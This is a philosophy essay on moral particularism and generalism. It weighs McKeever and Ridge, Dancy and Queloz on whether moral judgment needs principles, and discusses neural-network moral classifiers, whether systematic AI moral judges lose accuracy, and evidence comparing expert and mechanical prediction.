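Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, reconstructs the first step. People can take in only so much, so someone who knows that an act is right must have noticed a limited number of reasons, which could in principle be listed. Any act with those reasons would then be right, as long as nothing in the situation stops them from being reasons and there are no other moral reasons.

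Leibowitz doubts that this is a real moral principle, because it seems to amount to no more than supervenience, which particularists already accept. Schroeder doubts that limited information needs a hedged principle to justify a moral verdict. After seeing 100 white swans, a person may justifiably infer that all swans are white. It is far from clear that her inference depends on a true principle about what 100 white swans show, other things being equal.

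In the second step, McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a woman of practical wisdom who visits an entirely alien culture. They think she could tell which acts are right there if she knew all the non-moral facts. The best explanation, they argue, is that she already knows every kind of fact that can be a reason or can enable, defeat, strengthen or weaken one, and understands how these facts interact. Otherwise, any of her verdicts could be wrong because of something she had never thought to check.

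In *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), Leibowitz describes this as a mental checklist. Wanda goes through the possible reasons and notes which are present. She then checks whether anything disables them or changes their strength. Finally, she finds the principle that covers this combination and deduces her verdict from it.

Critics have mostly attacked what this argument requires of a wise person. Schroeder sees no reason why someone who believes in moral knowledge must also think that anyone could judge every new situation correctly. He concedes that McKeever and Ridge do better when they appeal to fiction, since readers do judge acts in invented worlds. He also thinks the argument fits badly with their own view that anything can be a reason to believe anything. A detective has no complete list of possible clues, or of the ways a clue can mislead her, but she can still find out who fired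 the gun.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Thomas objects that McKeever and Ridge's argument requires a person who knows something to be able to rule out everything that could defeat her judgment. People do not normally meet this standard. A woman can know that her car is in the street without ruling out every way someone might have moved it.

Leibowitz argues that the checklist would make moral knowledge all or nothing. Ordinary people have no complete list, so either they know moral facts in some other way or they do not know any. If they do have another way, wise people may simply be better at it. The checklist is also implausible outside morality, since people can tell that something is dangerous without knowing everything that could make a thing dangerous.

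Leibowitz prefers to think of wisdom as a skill, and compares it to off-road motorcycling. A rider who has trained on some kinds of ground will easily manage slightly different ground, and will probably learn faster than a novice on very different ground. He then imagines Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda in familiar and similar places but cannot form any moral judgment in a radically alien one. He thinks it far from obvious that Wendy lacks practical wisdom. If she has it, a theory of practical wisdom does not have to explain Wanda.

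A more charitable reading is that McKeever and Ridge are reconstructing how a wise person could justify her verdicts, not describing how she thinks. Leibowitz considers this reading but replies that the checklist cannot explain her knowledge unless it describes how she actually thinks. McKeever and Ridge also say that she can articulate every consideration on the list, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she uses it unconsciously.

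McKeever and Ridge also argue from how people know particular moral facts. People learn by observation that an act causes pleasure, but they do not seem to learn by observation alone that this makes the act right. A generalist can say that they know a principle a priori (independently of observation) and combine it with what they observe. Dancy has no principle to appeal to. He holds that people know a priori which considerations are reasons for what in the case before them, even though those facts could have been otherwise. Leibowitz agrees that this is hard to accept. He suggests that people might instead know a priori that lying normally counts against an act, which allows for exceptions. He also notes that McKeever and Ridge have not identified any exceptionless principles that people know and use to deduce their verdicts.

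These replies make it doubtful that a wise person needs a complete list of principles, but they do not show that she could judge well without a pattern in the moral facts. The motorcyclist's skill carries over to new ground only because the new ground resembles the old, and Leibowitz says the same of moral skill. In his example, Wendy makes no mistakes in the alien place because she forms no judgments there, whereas a judge who brought an incomplete checklist would reach verdicts and might not realize that anything was missing.

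### Networks that sort moral cases

Dancy has suggested that neural networks can help explain how people classify situations without relying on principles. A neural network is a computer program made up of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, the program receives examples with the right answers and adjusts the connections until its own answers match, so nobody has to write down a rule for telling the cases apart.

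Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, examined this suggestion by building simple recurrent networks that classify moral cases. These networks process input step by step and keep a trace of the earlier steps. He concluded that such models raise problems for Dancy.

Guarini's argument relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, but a computer might still use it. Guarini notes that one version of the Debian operating system had over 200 million lines of code, which would fill about 1,000 volumes. So even if people cannot consciously reason with a very long principle, their minds might still represent one, though he does not claim that they do.

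Guarini also thinks that Dancy has trouble explaining why some cases seem more similar than others. When people argue by analogy, they compare cases in several respects at once, and Guarini takes contributory principles to be attempts to state those respects. For instance, killing a blameless person and killing a culpable one are similar because both are killings. If the principle that killing a human counts against an act helps to explain such comparisons across many cases, including permissible killings, that is some evidence for it. The victim's blamelessness might then be only an intensifier, which strengthens the reason against killing. Dancy distinguished reasons from intensifiers to defend holism, but here the distinction helps his opponents.

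Guarini does not expect a short code for the whole of morality. Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, but a stranger would have to ask her parents first. Whether a promise is permissible depends on family ties, jobs and earlier promises, and Guarini doubts that a surveyable standard could cover all of this in non-moral terms. The prospects are better in narrower areas, and he cites work by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who used machine learning to derive a surveyable principle for a small part of biomedical ethics.

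Suppose a network sorted new moral cases correctly, but nobody could state the rule it was following. In support of their view, particularists could say that it judges well without principles, and generalists could say that it must have found a pattern.

A small network for the 20 features shows that both would be partly right. It might have 20 inputs, ten middle units and one output unit. Training would set 221 numbers: 200 for the connections into the middle units, ten for the connections from there to the output, and 11 for the thresholds of the middle and output units. These numbers would fix a verdict on all 1,048,576 combinations of features. If the network gave the right verdict on nearly all of a large and varied set of cases not used in training, there would almost certainly be a pattern in cases of that kind. If its inputs were also wholly non-moral, this would be strong evidence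 against the strong version of shapelessness.

Generalists who want principles would still have reason to be disappointed, because the network's 221 numbers are hardly a manageable set of moral principles. They would fit on a single page, but reading them would not teach anyone what makes an act wrong or enable them to explain a verdict. The network also does not use a principle to reach its verdicts, although its calculations follow fixed arithmetic. A researcher might later find a short rule that gives the same verdicts, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

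McDowell could also point out how much human judgment went into the experiment before the network calculated anything. Somebody had to choose the 20 features, which were the only facts the network could use, and decide which of them each case had. If one feature was whether a joke was cruel, a person had already made the hardest judgment. Even if all the features were non-moral, choosing them meant deciding which facts might matter, and McDowell thinks that seeing which facts matter is a large part of virtue.

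A test of this kind measures whether the network agrees with the people who supplied the answers. If they share a prejudice, the network may learn it as easily as anything else. For a moral realist, the network's success on new cases would then be evidence of a pattern in what those people think, and evidence of a pattern in the moral facts only to the extent that their verdicts are true.

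## Whether a more systematic AI judge could be less accurate

Suppose that engineers train a network to judge moral cases and then add a second stage, which compares each verdict with a short list of principles and reverses any verdict that does not fit. The second stage makes the program more systematic. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could still object that it makes the program less accurate:

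1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.
2. Some of these truths do not follow from any manageable set of principles.
3. A judge that revises its verdicts to fit a manageable set of principles will therefore sometimes replace a true verdict with a false one.
4. To that extent, revising its verdicts makes the judge less accurate.

The argument applies to people as well as to computer programs, and it relies on two assumptions. The judge must be right about some of the exceptional cases before it revises anything, because otherwise it has no true verdicts about them to lose. Its principles must also cover those cases. If a program's rule about promises applied only where nobody had used threats or fraud, the program would not revise its verdicts on promises made under threat.

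The most doubtful premise is that some moral truths follow from no manageable set of principles. Holism does not establish this, since reasons whose force varies with context can still follow a rule. Brad Hooker, who rejects particularism, suggests in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* that people find it attractive partly because no attempt so far to codify morality as a list of strictly ranked rules has been plausible. Those failures are evidence against strict rankings, but not against Ross's duties, which he never ranked, and they may not count against hedged principles either. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from how people learn moral words allows for exceptions to any pattern but does not show that there are any. A realist can reasonably accept the premise, but nobody has proved it.

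### Deciding against one's own precedent

Dancy complains of people who refuse to make the decision the facts plainly call for because they cannot reconcile it with one they made on a quite different occasion. For example, a head teacher might once have refused to let a pupil resit an exam after oversleeping. Another pupil now oversleeps after sitting up all night with her sick mother. The head teacher can see that she should have another chance, but he refuses because he cannot state a principle that would allow it without reopening the earlier case.

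In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy blames such mistakes on the assumption that a feature must count the same way in every case. He writes that "incorrigible error is the worst of all worlds" and is especially wary of people who pride themselves on never departing from their principles. If they see each case only through those principles, they may misjudge what matters in it and then refuse to reconsider.

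Dancy also describes an error that principles might prevent. A special pleader thinks an act would be wrong for most people but not for him, and since any two acts differ somehow, he can always find a difference to cite. A principle against making exceptions in one's own favour would rule out such excuses. Dancy thinks the real remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, though he admits that either method can fail. But looking again relies on the same judgment that has just gone wrong, so a special pleader may do better to follow the principle. A program could learn the same excuses from the verdicts of the people who trained it.

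### New errors and overall accuracy

Revising verdicts may correct more errors than it causes. Suppose a judge decides whether each of 1,000 cases is right or wrong, and gets 900 correct. It then reverses every verdict that conflicts with its principles. The table shows three possible results.

| True verdicts that clash | False verdicts that clash | True verdicts lost | False verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts after revision |
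|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 45 | 60 | 915 |
| 10% | 60% | 90 | 60 | 870 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 10 | 820 |

The realist's argument is partly right in every row, because the judge always overrules some true verdicts. But when only 5% of its true verdicts clash with the principles, the judge becomes more accurate overall despite making 45 new errors.

Reversing verdicts improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed verdicts were false. Let a be the share of true verdicts that clash with the principles and b the share of false ones. For a judge that starts out 90% accurate, revision helps only if

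0.1 × b > 0.9 × a

so false verdicts must be more than nine times as likely to clash as true ones. For a judge that starts out 60% accurate, they need only be more than one and a half times as likely. The better a judge already is at individual cases, the more reliable its principles must be before it should let them overrule it. Realists who worry about systematization therefore have a stronger case against imposing principles on an excellent judge than on a mediocre one.

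A judge's verdicts can also be orderly without any revision. Two programs might give the same 1,000 verdicts, all consistent with a short list of principles, even though only one program used the list. The other may have judged each case on its own features and given orderly verdicts because the facts in those cases were orderly, in which case the orderliness did not make it less accurate. To find out whether a program gave up true verdicts for the sake of order, one would have to know what it would have decided without its principles and which of those decisions were true.

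In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) similarly distinguishes a model that gives consistent answers from one that uses consistency to find its answers. He argues that this method works well in subjects like geography but may work badly in ethics.

### The web of truth

Queloz begins with a 2024 interview in which Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about large language models. These programs learn to produce text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in vast amounts of writing. Amodei was optimistic that they could represent the world fully and accurately, even though that writing has gaps and mistakes, because he thought that there was a fairly simple "web of truth" in which "all the true things are connected", whereas lies do not fit in.

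Queloz takes this to mean that truth is systematic, which involves consistency and coherence. Truths are consistent if they do not contradict one another, and coherent if they support one another, so that some can be inferred from the rest. Consistency alone is a weak requirement. Unrelated facts can be consistent, and astronomers kept the Ptolemaic model of the universe consistent with their observations by adding more and more small circles to the orbits.

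Coherence would help a model fill gaps. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single x, in the middle-left square. Suppose someone loses the information that the x is not in the third column. She still knows that there is exactly one x, that it is not in the first or third row, and that it is not in the third square of the second row. The x must therefore be in the first or second square of the second row, so she can work out again that it is not in the third column.

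Coherence would also help a model correct mistakes. A detective may believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story. If the story later conflicts with something she has established beyond doubt, she can reconsider everything those witnesses told her. A model could similarly reassess unreliable parts of its training data. If two accounts of the world were equally coherent, the model could give more weight to sources that people had certified as reliable.

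One mistake could lead to others, and Queloz credits the medieval philosopher Walter Burley with noticing how. Suppose a woman knows that Paris is west of Prague and that Keats died in Rome. She can infer that either Paris is west of Prague or Keats did not die in Rome. If she later becomes convinced that Paris is not west of Prague, it seems to follow that Keats did not die in Rome. A careful reasoner can avoid this, because she accepted the either-or statement only because she believed Paris was west of Prague, and should give up both. But a model that kept the statement could move from one falsehood to another without contradicting itself.

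According to Queloz, the usual training methods reward consistency only indirectly. In the first stage, a model learns which words are likely to come next. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave "dog" a probability of about 59% after "the best type of pet is a", and "horse" less than 1%. This stage encourages consistency because a consistent continuation is often a likely one. Later stages train the model on good examples that people have chosen and on people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to mark down contradictions. Queloz found that the models available in early 2025 were prone to lose coherence in long conversations, but his main argument does not depend on this, because it concerns what even a very capable model could infer from other truths if the subject itself were not systematic.

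### Why moral truth might not form a web

Queloz calls a subject asystematic if its truths do not fit together in this way. He argues that ethics is at least partly asystematic because of value pluralism, which he presents as four claims. The example of a woman who wonders whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings can illustrate them.

Pluralists start from the view that honesty and the friend's happiness are distinct values, and that neither is a form of the other or of some third value. Utilitarians typically disagree, because they measure both by a single value, such as happiness or preference satisfaction.

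Pluralists add that many values are incompatible. The woman cannot be fully honest and fully kind here, and more time or money would not help, because the conflict is between the values themselves. Similar conflicts can arise between justice and mercy, or between liberty and equality, even for one person with a settled outlook.

Pluralists also hold that many values are incommensurable. There is no common unit for measuring a loss of honesty against a gain in kindness, and no general rule that one always comes first. But as Queloz notes, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can compare things without a single scale, and the woman can still have good reasons to think that honesty matters more on this occasion.

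Pluralists conclude from these claims that we should not necessarily expect truths about values to form a system. Queloz supports this by contrasting how people respond to conflicts between factual beliefs and conflicts between values. If someone finds that two of her beliefs about geography conflict, she normally loses confidence in them until she finds the mistake. But if she decides to tell a friend a painful truth, she need not conclude that kindness never mattered. She may regret the hurt and try to make up for it. Queloz takes her regret, which acknowledges a real loss, as a sign that honesty and kindness both had a genuine claim on her.

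Queloz cites several philosophers who defend related views. Thomas Nagel wrote that truth in science, mathematics and history has to form a consistent system, but that our evaluative beliefs are "not part of the attempt to describe a single world". David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argued in a joint 1978 essay that moral philosophy starts from a great variety of human concerns, many of which conflict. Looking for a simple theory makes sense in physics because a hidden level of reality may explain what people observe. Wiggins and Williams thought that ethics has no such hidden level, and no "secret axiological ordering principle" (a concealed rule for ranking values).

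Some philosophers doubt that even science forms a single system. Nancy Cartwright compares the sciences to a loose collection of balloons, but in her picture they are all tied to the same material world. Queloz thinks that values are not tied to anything comparable. Truths about geography fit together on a map because the Earth's surface fits together, he argues, but the moral landscape may be fragmented. He adds that this would be unsurprising if our values come from many different traditions.

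If morality is fragmented, making a model's account of it more consistent can make that account less accurate. Queloz's example is a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2024, which extracts moral, legal and social requirements from a language model and filters them for consistency. Queloz objects that if the true requirements conflict, the filtering distorts the model's representation of them.

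Queloz is more favourable to Kaleido, a system by Sorensen and colleagues that represents conflicts explicitly. Its training data contain about 218,000 values, rights and duties connected to 31,000 situations. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, discards irrelevant or repetitive ones, and estimates how relevant each remaining one is and whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. Queloz thinks this can remind people of considerations they have overlooked. But if moral truths are asystematic, Kaleido cannot use some of them to correct errors about others or to work out what its training data leave out.

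### Competing values are not contradictions

Generalists can accept most of these examples. "The lie's dishonesty counts against it" and "the lie's kindness counts in its favour" can both be true because they concern different features of the lie. Ross built his theory around such conflicts. A filter that deleted one of the two statements would distort the moral facts, but only because its designers had mistaken two contributory claims for contradictory verdicts on the whole act. A program that records what each feature counts for or against can keep both statements without inconsistency.

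A real dilemma is harder, because it seems to produce conflicting overall verdicts. Suppose that a doctor ought to stay with one patient, ought to go to another, and cannot do both. This leads to a contradiction only if we add two principles, that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that people ought to do only what they can do. Together they imply that the doctor can do both, which is false. Kantians avoid the contradiction by denying that both obligations were real. Williams kept both obligations and rejected the first principle.

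A moral realist who thinks that dilemmas exist can follow Williams, and should want an AI judge to report both obligations. But she should not say that moral truths contradict one another, because if two claims contradict each other, at least one is false. For a realist, Queloz's argument is stronger as a doubt about coherence than as a doubt about consistency, because the moral truths might all be compatible even if we could infer little about some of them from the others.

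Value pluralism alone does not show this either. Ross was a pluralist, but if his duties are as constant as he thought, a model that learns that dishonesty counts against one lie can infer that it counts against the next. The truths about what counts for or against an act would then be highly systematic, although the overall verdicts might not be. To show that the truths about individual reasons are asystematic too, a pluralist would need something like Dancy's holism, on which a feature that counts for one act may count against another, and would also have to show that this variation follows no rule.

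Even the overall verdicts may support one another to some extent. If the woman ought to tell her friend the truth about a bad business plan, she probably ought to tell another friend the truth about a very similar plan, whether or not honesty and kindness can be measured on the same scale. People could hardly learn to judge new cases if such inferences never worked. Queloz's conclusion allows for this, because he holds only that ethics will be harder for models to the extent that it is asystematic. His four claims don't establish how asystematic it is.

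When a principle conflicts with a verdict that seems clearly true, a generalist judge can also keep the verdict and amend the principle. The head teacher might decide, for instance, that pupils may resit an exam if they missed it while caring for someone. He would then be right about this pupil's case and still be systematic.

This reply is particularly strong for AI judges, because whether a set of principles is manageable depends on who has to use it. No person could consult a moral code that filled 1,000 volumes, but Guarini's point about long computer programs suggests that a machine could. A realist who thinks morality has no short code therefore has no objection yet to a judge with a very long one. She would have an objection only if there were more exceptions than the machine could store or work out.

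If an AI judge amended its principles whenever they conflicted with a verdict, it would never overrule a true verdict, but it would never correct a false one either. Its principles would only record its existing opinions, including the mistaken ones. To learn from its principles, it must sometimes change a verdict to fit them.

### Reflective equilibrium and the evidence from fit

John Rawls proposed the best-known method for deciding whether to give up a verdict or a principle when the two conflict. A person goes back and forth between her considered judgments about cases and the principles she accepts, revising whichever seems less credible after reflection, until they fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The dinner guest whose principle against joking about disability clashed with her verdict on the party would ask which of the two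 she found more credible.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), which proposes that AI systems reason with several kinds of moral consideration, treats the method as a systematic way to integrate diverse intuitions, principles and judgments. The method does not favour one master value. Even particularists could use part of it, by comparing verdicts on different cases without expecting to find a principle.

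Reflective equilibrium allows a verdict to override a principle, so the realist's argument applies to it less directly than to a program that always follows its principles. A judge who uses the method well will keep many true exceptions. But she still treats a verdict's conflict with a principle as some evidence that the verdict is false, and a realist can ask why the conflict should count as evidence.

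A detective has reason to believe several independent witnesses when their accounts fit together, because they were all describing the same events and would probably have disagreed if they had made things up. Similarly, if the moral facts follow a pattern, fit among moral verdicts is evidence that they are true. True verdicts will tend to fit the pattern and many false ones will not, so a judge can use principles drawn from her clearest verdicts to find likely mistakes elsewhere.

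If the facts follow no pattern, true verdicts are no more likely than false ones to fit a given set of principles. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, 10% of the true verdicts and 10% of the false ones clash with the principles, so a clash is no evidence about whether a verdict is true. A judge who was 90% accurate and reversed every clashing verdict would bring her verdicts into equilibrium with the principles but make them less accurate, because she would lose nine true verdicts for each false one she corrected.

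Even where there is a pattern, fit between principles and verdicts is not enough for accuracy, because false beliefs can also support one another. Members of a ruling caste might hold principles about natural superiority that match their verdicts on hundreds of cases. Systematizing their judgments can lead them towards the truth only if some of those verdicts are credible for another reason. For factual questions, Queloz suggests using certified sources to decide between equally coherent accounts. In ethics, people often disagree about who should be certified.

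Moral facts may well follow a pattern in some areas and not in others. If so, the best policy would be to trust principles where they have a good record and let isolated verdicts stand elsewhere. For example, an AI judge might revise an odd verdict about an ordinary commercial promise, but only flag an odd verdict about what a daughter owes an estranged father. It is not easy to tell which areas follow a pattern. If a principle drawn from one set of confident verdicts also predicts another set, that is some reason to trust it, but only when most of those verdicts are true.

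### Which realists can use the argument

A realist who wants to use the argument must explain why some moral facts might follow no manageable pattern, and she cannot use all the reasons that Queloz reports. Nagel, for example, contrasts ethics with science by saying that moral beliefs are not part of the attempt to describe a single world. A realist cannot accept this if she thinks that moral facts are part of the world that true beliefs describe. She could instead hold, as Nagel does about reasons, that moral claims are true independently of anyone's opinion without describing a separate realm of things. Accuracy would then still mean having true verdicts, but the comparison with a map of a fragmented landscape would be misleading.

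The appeal to history is also awkward for realists, who hold that moral facts do not depend on what people believe. The mixing of many traditions can explain why people's moral beliefs are untidy, but not why the facts would be untidy too. Realists also cannot easily accept that nothing much is hidden in ethics. Many slave owners failed to see that slavery was wrong, so something important was hidden from them, even if it was not a ranking of values.

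Asystematic moral facts are still compatible with realism. Queloz cites Chappell, who rejects systematic moral theories and emphasizes that a realist about values can do so. McNaughton and McDowell are realists of this kind, and the argument suits them best.

It suits many naturalists less well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if an act's being right just is its maximizing human happiness, a true principle covers every case. A judge that applied this principle correctly would make no moral errors, although it could still miscalculate how happy people would be. But a naturalist might say that some natural fact grounds each reason in each case, and deny that any general law connects natural facts of one kind with moral facts of another.

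Some non-naturalists, such as Moore and more recently Russ Shafer-Landau, are also generalists. If Rosen and Enoch are right that a moral principle helps to make each wrong act wrong, then every moral fact has a principle behind it. They could use the argument only if there were too many such principles for a judge to manage, which is close to Holton's view. Someone who thinks, like Christine Korsgaard, that the categorical imperative is part of what it is to be a rational agent will have little use for the argument, whether or not she counts as a realist.

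A realist therefore needs more than realism to make the argument. She also needs a particular view of the moral facts, and her choice of view depends partly on the verdicts and principles that the argument is about. A utilitarian will regard most supposed exceptions as mistakes that a systematic judge would be right to correct, whereas McDowell would think that the systematic judge had failed to see many of them.

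### Objections that would apply to an accurate machine

Before Queloz wrote, philosophers had used the claim that morality is not codifiable to argue against machines. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections to autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to attack without a human decision. The first is that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment. They think such judgment takes abilities that a robot could not have, such as moral imagination or perceiving certain facts as moral considerations.

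This objection concerns machines that judge badly because they have only rules to go on, while the realist's argument concerns a judge that may have reached the right verdict and then abandoned it to fit a principle. The difference matters for networks, which do not need written rules. If a network classified moral cases well, the lack of a moral code would be a poor reason to expect bad verdicts from it, but could still be a good reason not to force its verdicts to fit a short code.

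The other objection from Purves and colleagues is that a weapon would not make its decisions for the right reasons, even if they were always the same as a good soldier's, or better. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is not moved by the moral considerations behind them. They do not conclude that such weapons would always be wrong to use, because making far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might outweigh the objection.

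In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives another reason to resist even accurate machines. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam stops treatment, his father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily. Sparrow thinks that Adam has hardly thought about his decision, but sees nothing shallow in using an app to calculate a mortgage. He argues that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that mathematical problems do not.

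Sparrow accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, so he is not arguing that Adam's app must be mistaken. A realist could agree that Adam should have thought harder and still believe the app gave him the right answer.

Queloz ends his paper with a similar claim. He distinguishes between asking what the relevant considerations recommend, which someone else could answer, and asking what I am to do, which only I can settle. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know the full case for each and still have to decide which considerations matter most to her. Queloz argues that the more values conflict, the more such judgments people have to make for themselves. This seems right about careers but less convincing about whether to break a promise to a stranger, because what matters most to the person who made the promise does not settle what she owes him.

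The published discussion of Queloz's paper has taken up this personal side of decisions. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that it counts against AI advisors tailored to one user's values and in favour of generalist advisors, which are not tailored to anyone. Queloz's reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), develops her point against personalized advisors, but argues that the asystematicity of ethics limits generalist advisors as well. Their exchange is about how far people should rely on AI advice, and a realist could side with either, whatever she thinks about the accuracy of systematic judges.

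## Whether following rules gives better verdicts than judging case by case

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to keep each of 100 promises. (The numbers here are invented.) The rule "always keep your promises" gives her the right verdict in 90 cases. It fails in the other ten because somebody threatened or deceived her, or because something far more urgent came up. If she ignores the rule and judges each promise on its merits, she will go wrong in some share e of the cases. Assume that she has no systematic bias, so she is as likely to be wrong about one promise as about any other. She can then expect to get

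100 × (1 − e)

cases right, which is more than 90 only if e is below 10%.

A more accurate rule is harder to beat by judging case by case. If she adds "unless someone threatened or deceived you", and this exception corrects eight of the ten cases the rule got wrong, the rule gets 98 of the 100 cases right. She then does better judging case by case only if she errs in fewer than 2% of cases. This assumes that she applies the exception correctly. If she also counts pestering as a threat, and so wrongly breaks three promises, the rule gets 95 cases right, and she does better without it if she errs in fewer than 5% of cases.

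These totals count every promise equally. If one of the remaining failures involves an injured child who needs her car, that mistake matters more than several missed lunches, and she might reasonably accept a lower total to avoid it.

### When to override a rule

Few people follow their rules without exception. Suppose the woman errs in 20% of cases when she relies on her own judgment, but she can also follow a rule and override it when it seems wrong. The table compares her options.

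| How she decides | Right verdicts in the 90 cases where the simple rule works | Right verdicts in the ten where it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the simple rule | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Always follows the rule with the exception clause | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Judges each case on its own | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Overrides the simple rule whenever she disagrees with it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Overrides the simple rule only when she is sure | 88 | 5 | 93 |

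If she overrides the rule whenever she disagrees with it, her verdicts are the same as they would be without it. She does better than the simple rule, and much better than her unaided judgment, if she overrides it only when she is sure. In the last row, she overrides the rule seven times and is right five times.

Overrides make her more accurate only if more than half of them are right, as with an AI judge that reverses its verdicts to fit its principles. The simple rule fails in ten of 100 cases, so to improve on it she must be more than nine times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. With the exception clause, the rule fails in only two of 100 cases, and she must be more than 49 times as likely. She should therefore be much slower to override a good rule than a crude one. All this depends on her feeling sure more often when she is right than when she is wrong,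 which is not true of everyone.

### Experts and formulas

Nobody has measured these error rates for moral verdicts in general, but psychologists have compared how accurately experts and formulas make predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the facts in someone's file, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.

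In the meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical prediction did so in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a substantial advantage.

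An earlier paper on the same studies, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describes the mechanical method as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. That is a little too strong if experts did substantially better in as many as one study in six. Still, someone who knows nothing else about the task should choose the mechanical method.

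Researchers who later reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most stringent set of results. The accuracy of both methods varied with what people were predicting, where the data came from and which kind of formula the researchers used.

These results are awkward for particularists, because many formulas give each fact a fixed weight and add up the weights, much as atomists treat reasons. Ross did not go that far, since he did not think anyone could state how to weigh his duties against one another. Yet formulas often do at least as well as experts who are free to let one fact change the significance of another. One likely explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next, and this inconsistency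 can outweigh the benefits of a subtler method.

### Zamzow's dilemma

In *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Jennifer Zamzow uses this literature to argue that particularists face a dilemma. If they advise people not to use rules in practical decisions generally, and rules lead to better decisions, their advice is bad. If they accept rules for other practical decisions but not for moral ones, they must explain what makes moral rules different.

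Dancy cannot easily say that moral rules are different, since his main argument for holism is that moral reasons work like other reasons. If he is right, we should expect a method that improves other decisions to improve moral ones too.

Particularists could instead accept rules as guides and deny only that they explain why acts are right or wrong. McKeever and Ridge mention this option in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, though they know of nobody who has taken it. Dancy could take it with little change to his view, since his later thesis is only that moral thought does not depend on principles. McNaughton would have to give up his claim that principles are useless or a hindrance.

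Zamzow, whose work partly favours rules, also argued in her dissertation *Moral Decision Making* (2013) that jurors will probably judge more fairly and accurately if they take the defendant's perspective than if they try to stay detached. Particularists would welcome this advice because jurors who follow it look closely at one person's situation.

### No agreed outcome to score against

A better answer for particularists is that moral verdicts differ from the predictions in these studies in two ways. The first is that researchers can check predictions against outcomes. If a clinician predicts that a patient will return to hospital within a year, researchers can see whether the patient does. They can also use past outcomes to choose the weights in a formula. They have no such outcome to check when the question is whether a woman was right to break her promise. They could ask a panel of people,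 but that would measure agreement with the panel.

The studies also give the formula and the expert a fixed set of facts, so they compare only ways of combining facts that somebody has already collected. McDowell thinks that much of a good person's skill lies in noticing which facts matter. An expert who combines 12 given facts less well than an equation may still notice a relevant fact that is not among them.

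This answer weakens Zamzow's argument but doesn't defeat it. If experts combine facts unevenly when researchers can check their answers, they probably also do so when nobody can. Particularists have no agreed outcome to score moral judgments against either, so they can't use scores to show that sensitive judges do better without rules.

A moral realist can also detect some errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose a judge considers the same 100 cases twice, a few months apart, and reverses her verdict on whether the act was wrong in 12 of them. If nothing relevant has changed, one verdict in each of those 12 pairs must be false. At least 12 of her 200 verdicts are therefore false, an error rate of at least 6%. She might still be more accurate than the simple rule about promises, but not than the one with the exception clause.

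The same test can show that a person judges unevenly, but not that she would do better by following a particular rule. Someone who followed a rule to break every promise would never reverse her verdicts, even though the rule is a bad one.

### Useless or a hindrance

McNaughton's claim combines two complaints, which the example of the 100 promises helps to separate. Principles are useless to a judge who makes fewer mistakes than she would by following them and who learns nothing from checking her verdicts against them. Such judges may exist, but a person who thinks she is one has usually not measured her error rate. Her experience isn't enough to show it, since the clinicians in the prediction studies were experienced professionals too.

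A more serious complaint is that principles hinder judgment. McNaughton calls inflexibility a "serious vice" and partly blames reliance on principles for it. Generalists often reply that they leave room for judgment. McKeever and Ridge accept that this reply is not enough, because the worry is that having a principle distorts the judgment people use alongside it.

In the last row of the earlier table, the woman corrects five of the rule's ten wrong verdicts. Suppose that having the rule makes her less attentive, so that she corrects only two and still wrongly overrides two right ones. She then gets 90 verdicts right, the same as if she had followed the rule blindly. The rule still helps her, because she would get only 80 right without it. It would hinder her only if she could get more than 90 right on her own.

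Zamzow answers the complaint with evidence that people can learn to use rules discriminately. That evidence does not show how well a particular person has learned to do so. For example, Dancy's head teacher, who refuses a resit because he once refused one to someone else, presumably has not learned to use rules this way.

Some principles also direct people's attention to relevant facts without settling what to do. Onora O'Neill's example is that teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities. A teacher who follows this principle needs to find out what her students can already read, but she still has to choose which book to set. Similarly, a judge who follows the principle that a punishment should be proportional to the crime still has to work out which crimes are worse.

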